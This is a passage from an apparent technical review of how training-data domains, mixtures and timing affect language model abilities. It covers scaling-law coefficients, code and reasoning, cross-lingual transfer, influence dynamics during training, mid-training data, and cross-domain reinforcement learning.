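log D_eff = log D + Σ (γⱼ + γₖ) σⱼₖ mⱼₖ, summed over all pairs of domains j and k.

Here mⱼₖ is almost exactly the smaller of log(1 + uⱼD) and log(1 + uₖD), so the scarcer domain limits the pair's combined effect. If the mixture contains no code, mⱼₖ is log 1, or zero, for every pair that includes code, and those combined effects disappear. The coefficient σⱼₖ is the same for every benchmark, but the formula multiplies it by the two domains' own coefficients. A positive σⱼₖ therefore acts like extra tokens on a benchmark that the two domains help and like missing tokens on one that they hinder.

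To fit these formulas, Hamidieh and colleagues collected 52 open models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. They sorted the models' training data into eight domains and tested the models on 11 benchmarks. More than half of the models solved no HumanEval problems, so the researchers measured the loss on the reference solutions instead. They also converted all results to a common scale based on how the models ranked, which makes the coefficients better suited to comparing domains than to predicting an actual loss.

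The table gives the coefficients for HumanEval, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its answer. It leaves out legal text, which the later training experiments did not use.

| Domain | HumanEval | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.34 | +0.67 | +0.31 |
| Code | +0.47 | +0.19 | +0.88 |
| Question-and-answer sites | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.14 |
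| Science | −0.08 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| Web text | −0.45 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| Encyclopaedias | −0.69 | +0.24 | −0.10 |
| Books | −0.90 | −0.67 | −0.32 |

Mathematics and code have positive coefficients on all three benchmarks, and books have negative ones. Encyclopaedias slow learning on HumanEval but speed it on GSM8K.

Formulas predicted programming scores much better when they distinguished between domains of training data. For models left out of the fitting, R², the share of the variation between models that a formula explains, rose from 0.41 to 0.92 on HumanEval and from 0.20 to 0.88 on MBPP, the test of basic Python exercises. The number of tokens therefore seems to be a poor guide to a model's programming ability unless we also know what kind of data they came from.

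The evidence for effects between pairs of domains is weaker. The largest effects were for code with science (+2.55) and code with mathematics (+2.40), while the effect for mathematics with books was negative. But a formula in which each domain acts alone predicts these models about as well as one that includes all the pairs. Adding the pairs raised the median R² from 0.906 to 0.912 and lowered the mean from 0.906 to 0.903.

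### Associations and controlled tests

The coefficients are associations, because they come from models that developers built for their own reasons. The models' data mixtures span eight domains, but two directions account for 95 per cent of the variation between them. One is mainly the share of code. The other is the combined share of books, science and legal text, which rise and fall together because several groups of models were trained on the Pile, a collection rich in all three. If the Pile models were worse at programming for an unrelated reason, the fitted formula could attribute the difference to books.

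The large coefficient for mathematics needs particular caution because mathematics never made up more than a few per cent of any mixture, so the estimate rests on small differences. The evidence on code is better because thirty of the models come from DataDecide, which trained similar models with chosen kinds of data removed, including some with no code. In a separate fit to those models, the exponent on data for HumanEval fell from 0.45 with the full mixture to 0.18 without code. The only mixture without mathematics also lacked code, so comparing it with the full mixture can't separate their effects.

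Hamidieh and colleagues then tested the coefficients by training new models on the best and worst mixtures predicted by their formula. For HumanEval, the predicted best was 50 per cent mathematics and 40 per cent code, and the predicted worst was 50 per cent books and 40 per cent encyclopaedias. In both mixtures, the other five domains got 2 per cent each. A balanced mixture weighted all seven domains equally. The table shows the loss on each benchmark's reference answers in bits per byte, where lower is better.

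| Benchmark | Parameters | Balanced | Predicted best | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 30 million | 1.268 | 1.110 | 1.503 |
| HumanEval | 150 million | 0.868 | 0.721 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K | 30 million | 1.818 | 1.779 | 1.935 |
| GSM8K | 150 million | 1.643 | 1.402 | 1.591 |
| IFEval | 30 million | 1.451 | 1.513 | 1.551 |
| IFEval | 150 million | 1.366 | 1.324 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons, but the predictions were less accurate when compared with the balanced mixture. The smaller model's predicted best mixture for IFEval did worse than the balanced one, and the larger model's predicted worst mixture for GSM8K did better. The HumanEval prediction was also fairly easy to get right, since few people would expect books and encyclopaedias to teach programming better than mathematics and code. The researchers chose the mixtures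 using only the coefficients for single domains, so the runs do not test whether code and mathematics are worth more together.

### Does code improve reasoning?

Many developers include code partly because they expect it to improve reasoning in general. Programs are precise and proceed in steps, so learning to write them might help a model with other multi-step problems. Early experiments supported this. Aryabumi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a corpus with about 25 per cent code gave the best overall results.

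*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect in 92 open models. Models with a higher share of code in their training data scored higher on HumanEval but lower on several language tasks, including HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. A share of 15 to 25 per cent seemed the best compromise. Because these were also associations, the researchers trained models with 460 million parameters on several mixtures. The results broadly agreed, and about 8 per cent code worked best for the language tasks alone. A small share of code may therefore help with language even if a large share does harm, though each of these models was trained on only 10 billion tokens.

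Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They separated standalone programs, with comments and explanations removed, from text that mixes code with explanations, such as a worked problem in finance. They trained models with and without the standalone programs, keeping the mixed text in both. When they left the programs out, they increased every other domain in proportion to keep the number of tokens the same.

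In the researchers' main model, including code lowered mathematics scores by an average of 14.38 per cent. This is a relative change, so a small drop in a low score can look large. They also trained four smaller models, in which the plain average of the mathematics scores was only 0.9 to 2.1 points lower with code. The table shows the 5-billion-parameter model, the largest of the four not built as a mixture of experts. MATH500 and OlympiadBench contain competition problems.

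| Benchmark | All data | Without code | Without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 48.8 | 25.0 | 49.4 |
| MATH500 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 11.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.6 | 12.9 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | 64.6 | 63.1 | 44.3 |
| MMLU | 52.0 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 58.3 | 61.0 | 60.0 |
| HellaSwag | 61.6 | 62.8 | 63.0 |

Code nearly doubled the HumanEval score and slightly lowered the scores for general knowledge, science and everyday situations. Its effect on mathematics varied by benchmark and model. All four smaller models did better on MATH500 without code, by 2.8 to 7.4 points, but better on OlympiadBench with it. The main model, however, scored 47 per cent lower on OlympiadBench with code. It is fairly safe to conclude that standalone code is not a general aid to reasoning in these models, but the results do not show that it reliably harms difficult mathematics.

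Mathematics data also had an inconsistent effect on programming. Removing it barely changed the 5-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score but lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's score from 24.4 to 9.2. These results are hard to reconcile with a coefficient for mathematics nearly three times as large as the one for code, unless the benefit depends heavily on the model and the rest of the mixture.

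Part of the apparent harm may come from the fixed budget, as with the data selected for single benchmarks, since removing code left more room for everything else, including mathematics. The experiment also compares only a full portion of code with none, so it could not detect a benefit from a small amount like the 8 per cent in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

Zhao and colleagues think their results differ from those of Aryabumi and colleagues mainly because the earlier study defined code more broadly, including Markdown and HTML, which often contain ordinary explanations. On this view, much of the benefit comes from text that sets out reasoning step by step, whether or not a computer could run it.

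To test the idea, they trained a classifier to distinguish code from ordinary web text, then used it to find mathematical writing with a similarly orderly structure. Replacing some of the other mathematics with this material raised mathematics scores by an average of 17.56 per cent and lowered programming scores by only about 1 per cent. Scores on one mathematics test, GSM8K, fell by 6.29 per cent, perhaps because its simpler problems need less structure. The selected examples showed more steps than those in a standard mathematics collection, but they were also about five times as long, so structure may not be the only reason for the gain.

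*Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) also found that data with explicit reasoning has broad benefits. Adding a large, varied collection of such data to a pretraining run of one trillion tokens produced gains of 28.4 per cent in mathematics and 9 per cent in code. A smaller, higher-quality collection helped much less. But if the large collection contained worked problems in both subjects, some of these gains would come from direct practice rather than transfer.

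### Transfer between languages

Languages are a useful test of transfer because researchers can collect the same general kind of text (web pages) in many of them. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments and provides the largest available table of transfer between languages. The main version covers every pairing of 30 languages, and an extended version covers 38.

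Their score compares two models with 2 billion parameters. One trains only on the target language, for 42 billion tokens. The other trains on equal amounts of the target and a second language until it reaches the same loss on the target. If the second language has no effect, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language. The score is

(84 − tokens needed) / 42,

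with tokens counted in billions. A bilingual model that needs only 63 billion gets a score of +0.5, and one that needs 105 billion gets −0.5.

The researchers measured fewer than 100 pairs this way. They estimated the rest by taking a model trained on about 420 languages, training it further on one, and recording how its loss on the others changed. These estimates had an R² of 0.85 on the measured pairs, which is good enough to show general patterns but leaves individual scores uncertain.

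Related languages often helped each other. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese did so, as did Swedish and Norwegian, and Indonesian and Malay. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages. A shared writing system mattered even more than a shared language family, probably because the same tokens appear in both languages. At this model size, though, adding a second language usually slowed learning of the target language. Even pairs with a common script averaged a score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for other pairs. A score of −0.23 means that the bilingual model needed about 12 per cent more text in the target language than a model trained on that language alone.

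Transfer in one direction did little to predict transfer in the other. The Pearson correlation between the two directions was −0.11 across all pairs. French and Spanish helped each other about equally, while the two scores for Chinese and Farsi were very different. The gradient rule predicts equal effects for a single small step, so the asymmetry must develop over many steps or come from the way the score measures progress. The estimates may add to the asymmetry, because they depend partly on the difference between how readily the two languages improve with further training.

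Longpre and colleagues also measured the cost of adding languages, using evenly divided mixtures of up to 50. Their formula is

L = L∞ + A K^0.11 / N^α + B K^(−0.04) / D^β,

where K is the number of languages and D is now the number of tokens in the target language. Going from 10 languages to 40 multiplies the term for model size by 4^0.11, an increase of about 17 per cent, because more languages share the same parameters. It also multiplies the term for data by 4^(−0.04), a decrease of about 5 per cent, because text in the other languages partly substitutes for text in the target. The formula thus contains both interference and transfer.

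The researchers calculate that quadrupling the number of languages while keeping the loss on each one unchanged requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total. Each language then gets 32 per cent less text than before. Compute rises by a factor of about 3.8, so the transfer saves a lot of data but very little compute.

Extra languages did less harm in larger models, as expected if languages compete for a model's capacity. In larger models, poorly matched pairs, such as English and Chinese, also harmed each other less, and well-matched pairs helped each other slightly more. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change with nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. At 240 million parameters, mixtures that improved results on one benchmark often worsened results on others of the same type. At one billion parameters,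 results on such benchmarks tended to improve together. The larger models had also trained on more than four times as many tokens, so size may not be the only cause.

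## How the usefulness of data changes during training

The usefulness of training data also depends on when the model sees it. The same example can improve performance on a task early in training and reduce it later. A training step on one example also changes the model's answers to questions it treats as similar, and what it treats as similar changes as it learns.

### How "dog" helps with "sparrow" and then hinders it

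Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the reversal in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, using a small network that learns the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network learns broad distinctions before fine ones, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats.

A simplified example with two features shows how this order produces a reversal. Dogs move and have fur, while sparrows move and have no fur. Suppose the network can't yet tell the two apart, so it makes the same predictions for both. At the start it predicts 0 for each feature, and a training step on "dog" moves each prediction a tenth of the way towards 1. For "sparrow", the squared error falls from 1 to 0.81 on movement and rises from 0 to 0.01 on fur, so the step helps. Later the network predicts 1 for movement and 0.5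 for fur, the average of the two animals. Another step on "dog" raises the prediction for fur to 0.55, and the squared error for "sparrow" rises from 0.25 to about 0.30. This step hurts because the network has already learned that both animals move, so the step changes only its prediction for fur, where they differ.

In Lee and colleagues' network, training on "dog" helped with "sparrow" while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, but hindered it later, while the network was learning to separate mammals from birds. Training on "dog" hindered "pine" from the beginning, because the network learned to separate animals from plants first.

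The researchers checked these results by retraining without "dog". When they removed it from the whole run, the losses on the other items changed over time in the same pattern. They also removed it for 100 of the 10,000 passes over the data, starting at different points. This hurt "cat" most around pass 3,000 and helped it most around pass 6,000. For "sparrow" the critical period came earlier, as expected if the network separates birds from mammals before it separates cats from dogs.

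### Measuring influence in the middle of training

Classical influence functions assume that training has settled at a minimum, so they give one set of scores for a whole run. Their formula also uses the inverse of the Hessian, which doesn't exist if some changes to the parameters leave the loss unchanged, as is common in large networks. Researchers usually add a constant to the Hessian to make it invertible. With this change, classical scores computed at successive checkpoints showed reversals in the toy network, but the original derivation no longer justifies those scores.

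Lee and colleagues mainly use Bayesian influence functions instead. These consider a range of parameter settings near a checkpoint and assign a higher probability to settings with a lower training loss. Giving an example x more weight in training shifts the probability towards settings where the loss on x is low. If the loss on the target task T also tends to be low there, the average loss on T falls. The rate at which it falls is the covariance

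Cov(L(x, θ), L(T, θ)),

taken over the settings θ. A positive covariance means that x helps with T. (Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front, so negative scores are the helpful ones in their results.) To estimate it, a program takes a random walk around the checkpoint and records both losses at every step. It needs no Hessian and no minimum, so it can be used at any point in training.

The covariance also suggests when influence should change. Suppose the model is moving from one broad type of solution, or phase, to another, and let π be the probability of the new phase. The covariance then splits exactly into two parts:

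average covariance within the phases + π(1 − π) Δₓ Δ_T,

where Δₓ and Δ_T are the differences between the phases in the average loss on x and on T. The between-phase term is zero when the model is entirely in one phase and largest when π is one half. It is positive if the new phase improves both losses, and negative if it improves one and worsens the other.

For example, suppose the covariance within each phase is −0.05, so x slightly hinders T both before and after the transition. The new phase lowers the loss on x by 1 and the loss on T by 0.4. At the midpoint, the between-phase term is 0.25 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.1, which raises the total covariance to +0.05. So x changes from harmful to helpful and then back. Examples whose losses change most between the phases have the highest peaks, so the peaks can help researchers identify what the model is learning.

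This theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains between it and ordinary gradient training. For the toy network, they displayed the version of their measure that best matched the retraining results, so the match is close partly because of that choice. The retraining results are more convincing evidence for the reversals because they don't depend on the measure.

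### Brackets and repeated phrases in language models

The researchers found similar changes in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. Very early in training, learning opening brackets helped the model learn closing brackets, and vice versa, presumably because both are punctuation. As the model learned to distinguish them, learning one soon began to hinder learning the other.

They also studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If "Curie" followed "Marie" earlier, a model with this ability predicts "Curie" after the next "Marie". The influence of tokens that can be predicted this way on one another began to grow after about 128 training steps, peaked at around 30,000 and then declined. In a similar model with more frequent checkpoints, this influence rose sharply just as the model formed induction heads, the components that copy the earlier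 continuation.

To test whether timing matters, Lee and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model several times, each time multiplying the loss on induction tokens by four during a different 500-step period. Without this extra weight, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Adding it from step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form as early as step 5,000, while adding it before step 2,000 delayed them or stopped stable heads from forming. Giving more weight to the data for a skill can therefore hold back that skill if it is done too early. The runs shared their initial parameters and data order, so the period of extra weight was the only deliberate difference. But the researchers describe only one run for each period, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to chance.

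Methods such as TracIn can hide reversals because they add up an example's influence over many checkpoints. An example that lowers the loss by 0.03 early in training and raises it by 0.03 later gets a total of zero, the same as one that never had any effect.

### How quickly a ranking of code goes out of date

Xing and colleagues measured the change on a larger scale by scoring their 20,000 code samples at five checkpoints of the same model, after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 billion tokens of training. The rank correlation with the scores at 20 billion tokens was 0.56 at 40 billion, 0.37 at 60 billion, 0.29 at 80 billion and 0.26 at 100 billion. The earliest scores would therefore be a poor guide to which data was useful at the end of training.

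Noise lowers all these correlations, but it probably can't explain the whole decline. The scores at 100 billion tokens were reliable enough to correlate at 0.69 with those at 80 billion. If the noise at each checkpoint is independent, Spearman's correction puts the true correlation between the earliest and latest scores at 0.26 / (0.56 × 0.69) at most, or about 0.67. The learning rate stayed constant for most of the run, so changes in it are unlikely to be the main cause.

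The rankings became more stable as training went on. Rankings from checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart had a correlation of 0.56 at the start, 0.60 between 60 and 80 billion tokens, and 0.69 at the end. This may be simply because another 20 billion tokens doubles the amount of training at the earliest checkpoint but increases it by only a quarter at 80 billion.

Clearly harmful samples stayed harmful more consistently than useful samples stayed useful. Of the samples with below-average scores at 20 billion tokens, 69 per cent were also below average at 100 billion, compared with about half expected by chance. The figure was clearly higher for samples at least half a standard deviation below average, though Xing and colleagues give it as 79 per cent in one place and 88 per cent in another. Among useful samples, counting only those at least half a standard deviation above average raised consistency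 from 68 to just 73 per cent, even though that comparison covered a shorter period, starting at 40 billion tokens. A corrupted file is probably bad at every stage, while a good example loses its value once the model has learned from it. It therefore seems safer to remove the worst data once, before training, than to choose the best data once.

Data can be scored again as training proceeds. Xing and colleagues tried this by training a small language model to predict the scores and using it to choose new data every 20 billion tokens. The small model's predictions had a rank correlation of at most about 0.16 with the measured scores, and the selected data did no better than random data. Knowing that the value of data changes is therefore of limited practical use unless that value can be measured again with little compute.

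### Literature early and science late

The code scores are tied to particular tasks. Nishida and colleagues looked for a more general pattern in 18 training runs from the Pythia family, with models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Their measure, which compares each example's gradient step with the final parameters, can be written as follows. If the current parameters are θ, the final ones are θ* and a step changes the parameters by Δ, the squared distance to the final parameters falls by

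2Δ · (θ* − θ) − |Δ|².

Suppose a model with two parameters is at (0, 0) and will end training at (1, 0). A step of (0.1, 0) reduces the squared distance to that endpoint by 0.19, while a step of (0, 0.1) increases it by 0.01.

In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, the researchers compared equal numbers of examples from 26 subjects and looked at those with the highest and lowest 5 per cent of scores. In the first half of training, a large share of the lowest-scoring examples came from science and computing. Later, these subjects' share of the highest-scoring examples grew, and literature became more common among the lowest. Most other runs, which had different model sizes, initial parameters and data orders, showed a similar crossover. The exception was a run that other researchers had already identified as faulty.

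The hardest fifth of the texts supplied about 20 per cent of the total contribution early in training, 25 per cent in the middle and about 20 per cent again at the end, so the results don't support a simple progression from easy to hard text. Towards the end, 8 to 10 per cent of examples moved the model away from its final parameters, compared with at most about 1 per cent in the first half.

This distance is an imperfect guide to performance, partly because it counts equal changes in any two parameters equally, even if one barely affects the output and the other affects it a great deal. Networks with very different parameters can also behave identically, and a step towards a different but equally good set of parameters would count as a step in the wrong direction. In the two-parameter example, the step of (0, 0.1) might greatly improve the model's algebra and still get a negative score.

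The final parameters are also only the endpoint of one training run. When Nishida and colleagues used the parameters from step 140,000 instead of the final ones from step 143,000, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.997 with the originals. Parameters from much earlier steps gave markedly different rankings. Training on more code would have produced different final parameters and perhaps different conclusions about which data was useful. The results for early training are the least certain, because the estimates rely on widely spaced checkpoints. In the smallest model, the estimates' rank correlation with exact values was 0.59 early in training and 0.95 late.

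In the most important check for choosing data, the researchers used a version of TracIn to measure how training examples affected the loss on held-out text about literature, science, computing and hobbies. The crossover didn't consistently appear. Early in training, the most helpful examples often came from the same subject as the held-out text, especially for science. Science text can therefore help a model predict science from the start, even while it does little to move the model towards its final parameters.

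Still, other methods also suggest that specialised material becomes more important later in training. Nishida and colleagues cite in-run Shapley values from Wang and colleagues showing that general web text contributed most to a mathematical target early on and less later. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* recorded when a model learned individual tokens from a mixture that contained every domain throughout. On average, the model learned tokens from books, papers and web pages first, then mathematics and factual material, and finally explicit reasoning, question-and-answer text and code. The model learned tokens from papers early, so a text's difficulty and structure may matter more than whether it is scientific.

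### Saving data for mid-training

Many developers already save selected data for mid-training. In Olmo 3, web pages made up 76 per cent of the pretraining mixture but only about 27 per cent of the mid-training mixture, while code rose from 7 to 20 per cent. One reason, according to Ettinger and colleagues, is that some valuable sources are too small to have much effect when mixed into trillions of tokens. Another is that collections of questions and answers can raise benchmark scores so much that they obscure the effects of other data.

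They compared two specialised mixtures of 100 billion tokens with the final mixture. One contained more web text, questions and instructions but no mathematics, code or worked reasoning. The other contained more mathematics, code and reasoning but no questions or instructions.

| Mid-training mixture | Science questions | Other multiple-choice questions | Written answers | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
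| General text and questions | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 35.6 |
| Final mixture | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 31.2 |

Leaving out mathematics, code and reasoning data lowered mathematics scores by about 30 points and brought almost no benefit elsewhere. Leaving out question and instruction data raised scores by 3.5 points in mathematics and 4.4 in code but lowered them by up to 7.8 points on the other tests. A small amount of the right data may be enough for some abilities, and adding more may displace other useful data.

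Single sources also had mixed effects. In runs of 10 billion tokens, replacing half the web text with multiple-choice questions made from Reddit posts raised MMLU from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered HumanEval from 16.0 to 14.5. In a shorter run, adding two sets of generated reasoning problems raised HumanEval from 7.9 to 19.5 but lowered MMLU from 55.2 to 53.7. Yet adding many kinds of instructions and worked reasoning together, while keeping the total number of tokens the same, improved every group of tests by 1.1 to 5.6 points. Breadth may explain the difference, as it did when data was selected for many benchmarks at once.

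Ettinger and colleagues also found that the mixture of web topics they had optimised for pretraining was no better in mid-training than the natural proportions. But they didn't test the same specialised data at different points in training, so their results don't show that saving it for mid-training was better than using it earlier.

### Is it better to wait?

In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) directly tested the effect of when specialised data is introduced. They trained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, mostly web text, and started mixing in specialised data at different points. They then fine-tuned each model on a target task and measured the loss.

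The benefits were narrow. In the largest model, mixing in code lowered the loss on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, while mathematics, instructions, factual questions and better web text left it practically unchanged. Mathematics lowered the loss on GSM8K from 0.942 to 0.851, and code lowered it slightly, to 0.927. Both code and mathematics slightly raised the loss on science questions. At least in the smaller models, data helped most when its token frequencies were closer to the target task's than those of ordinary web text were.

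Mixing in code early also worked better than switching to it completely near the end. A 160-million-parameter model that trained on 20 per cent code from 12.6 billion tokens onwards reached a loss of 2.134 on Python. One that switched entirely to code at 83 billion tokens reached a higher loss of 2.219, although it saw about 45 billion tokens of code and the first model saw about 23 billion. It was also worse at predicting web text. The two models differed in both the timing and the proportion of code, so this comparison can't separate the effects of each.

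The researchers therefore varied both when code was introduced and its share of the data. When code was introduced early, a share of 80 per cent gave the best results on Python, but when it was introduced at 105 billion tokens, 80 per cent was much worse than 10 per cent. Raising the share didn't make up for a delay. Results worsened as the start moved from 42 billion tokens with 10 per cent code to 63 billion with 20 per cent and 84 billion with 30 per cent, although the later starts included more code in total.

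Liu and colleagues suggest that models become less able to adapt as training proceeds. The learning rate also fell throughout these runs, so late data had less effect per token. That could explain why late code helped less, but not why a large share of late code did worse than a small share. The timing experiments tested only code on the two smallest models, so the best timing may differ for other data or much larger models.

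Some data seems to be most useful when a model trains on it before any ordinary text. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) tested training on abstract data before, during and after training on natural language. The abstract data helped most when it came first and less when it was inserted partway through. When it came last, it did not improve question answering on average, even with the best learning rate tried. Adding more rounds of abstract data during language training had mixed effects, so the early benefit did not come simply from the amount of abstract data.

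### Data whose value appears only later

The best time to use data also depends on when one measures the result. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained a model on web text, then on text about music, and finally on chemistry. For some versions, pretraining also included part of the music data. When training on music continued until it stopped helping, all versions performed almost equally well on music. After the chemistry training, the versions with early exposure had lost less of their ability on music, so the benefit appeared mostly after further training.

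The benefit of early exposure to music remained when every model saw each piece of music data only once, so that early exposure did not mean more music in total. Saving all of the music for the dedicated phase gave the lowest loss immediately afterwards, but moving some of it into pretraining gave better retention after the later chemistry training. Early exposure had similar benefits with other combinations of music, chemistry and instructions, in models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters. *Front-Loading Reasoning* likewise reports that high-quality pretraining data can have benefits that appear only after fine-tuning.

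Data that makes a model worse at first can be valuable later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 billion parameters on a constant amount of filtered web text. They added different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, so that it made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the mixture. They then tried to make the models less toxic using methods including an instruction in the prompt, fine-tuning on good answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for text the models wrote in response to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about different social groups.

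| Treatment | No toxic data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The toxic posts made the untreated model worse but improved the result of every treatment. With weak steering, the model trained with toxic data was less toxic than the one trained without it, and its loss on ordinary text was almost the same (2.65 against 2.63). Strong steering reduced the toxicity of the model with 10 per cent toxic data to 2.6, but raised its loss to 3.23. Toxicity after steering was lowest when around 10 per cent of the training data was toxic, and rose again with larger shares.

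Li and colleagues think the toxic posts gave the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity. A network has more concepts to represent than independent directions for them, so rare concepts may share directions with unrelated ones. Shifting the model away from toxicity would then disturb other abilities too. In support of this explanation, simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the activations of a model trained with 25 per cent toxic data than from those of a model trained without any. But this doesn't show that the model itself uses the same information. The experiment used small models, one source of toxic text and an automatic tool to rate toxicity, so the best share of toxic data for a larger model could be very different, or zero.

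## Whether post-training on one subject improves others

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, so researchers can train a separate copy of a model on each subject and test every copy on all of them. In reinforcement learning, mathematics scores rise after training on almost anything, while some other skills improve only after training on the same kind of problem. It is harder to establish how much of the rise in mathematics scores is real transfer.

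### Learning from answers a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as equations or coding exercises with tests. The model gets no solutions to imitate. It writes several of its own for each problem, and each earns a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The most common method in this research, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then gives each solution the advantage

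A = (r − m) / s,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If two of eight solutions are correct, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each correct solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem teaches nothing. The model can therefore learn only from problems it already solves occasionally.

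### One subject at a time

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had not been post-trained. Each copy trained on 5,000 problems from one subject. The science problems were multiple-choice, the logic problems were about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles were of 36 types. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of training, with the gain in brackets. GPQA is a test of graduate-level science.

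| Trained on | MATH500 | GPQA | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.3 (+25.7) | 19.6 (+9.0) | 30.3 (+9.0) | 5.9 (+3.8) |
| Science | 62.6 (+20.8) | 36.9 (+27.3) | 25.9 (+3.6) | 3.9 (+2.3) |
| Logic | 60.6 (+24.2) | 21.5 (+13.4) | 97.7 (+76.6) | 6.2 (+3.4) |
| Puzzles | 58.4 (+18.2) | 29.2 (+18.5) | 32.9 (+12.8) | 29.0 (+26.7) |

Training on any of the four subjects raised the MATH500 score by 18 to 26 points, and logic problems helped almost as much as mathematics problems. But the logic score reached 98 per cent with logic data and at most 33 per cent without it, and doing well on puzzles also required training on puzzle data.

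Mathematics training raised the model's score on GPQA, a science test, from about 10 per cent to 19.6, but this may not reflect better science. GPQA questions have four options, so both scores are below the 25 per cent or so expected from guessing. Presumably many of the model's early answers did not name an option in a form that the scoring program could read, and the model may have learned only to state its answers properly.

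Comparing the trained models with one another is safer, because they all had a chance to learn this. The model trained on mathematics scored 4 to 8 points higher than the others on MATH500, and the model trained on logic scored at least 65 points higher than the others on logic.

### The order of subjects

Yang and colleagues also trained models on one subject after another. Mathematics followed by science gave 83.3 per cent on MATH500 and 40.8 on GPQA, while science followed by mathematics gave 77.8 and 25.4. A model trained only on science scored 38.3 on GPQA, so the later mathematics training removed most of the gain over guessing. The researchers don't offer a mechanism. One possible reason is that mathematics training rewards answers that are numbers or expressions, so the model may have become less likely to answer GPQA's questions with a letter. But this would not explain why the model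 that started with science also scored 5 points lower on mathematics than one trained on mathematics alone.

They then compared all six orders of three subjects with a mixture of the three. The table shows the best and worst orders for mathematics, science and logic.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each subject | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
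| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 70.0 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

These scores come from a separate evaluation, in which the mathematics model scored 82.8 on MATH500, compared with 66.3 in the other evaluation, and the logic model scored 88.1 on logic, compared with 97.7. Test settings can evidently change scores as much as many of the transfer effects do, so scores from the two evaluations are not comparable.

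The published training settings list only one random seed, so differences of a point or two are unreliable. The effect of order is more reliable because it appeared in two sets of subjects, this one and another with puzzles in place of logic. In both, every order with mathematics before science had a higher average than every order with science before mathematics.

Mixing the subjects gave the best average in both sets, and better results in science, logic and puzzles than training on each alone. In *One Step, One Lead*, by contrast, joint training had a clear disadvantage in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and a smaller one in code. Chat has no single correct answer, so training on it may reward a style of writing that suits mathematics badly. Yang and colleagues rewarded correct answers in every subject, so their subjects may conflict less.

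### Why other experiments disagree

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six subjects, or on all six sets together. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved with training on other subjects, while performance in logic, simulation (working out what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables improved mainly with training on the same subject. A model trained on all six subjects matched or beat the single-subject models, but it had six times as many training problems.

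Transfer depended on the test's difficulty as well as its subject. Training on other subjects readily raised scores on easier tests such as MATH500 and HumanEval, but it helped much less on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a set of harder programming problems. A researcher who tested only on MATH500 would therefore find far more transfer to mathematics than one who tested only on AIME.

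The difficulty of the training problems can also change which tasks benefit. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a full range of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, the smaller model's AIME score rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but its HumanEval score fell from 82.3 to 73.1. Scores on LiveCodeBench hardly changed. The HumanEval score dropped sharply after about 100 steps, so a shorter run might not have shown the decline.

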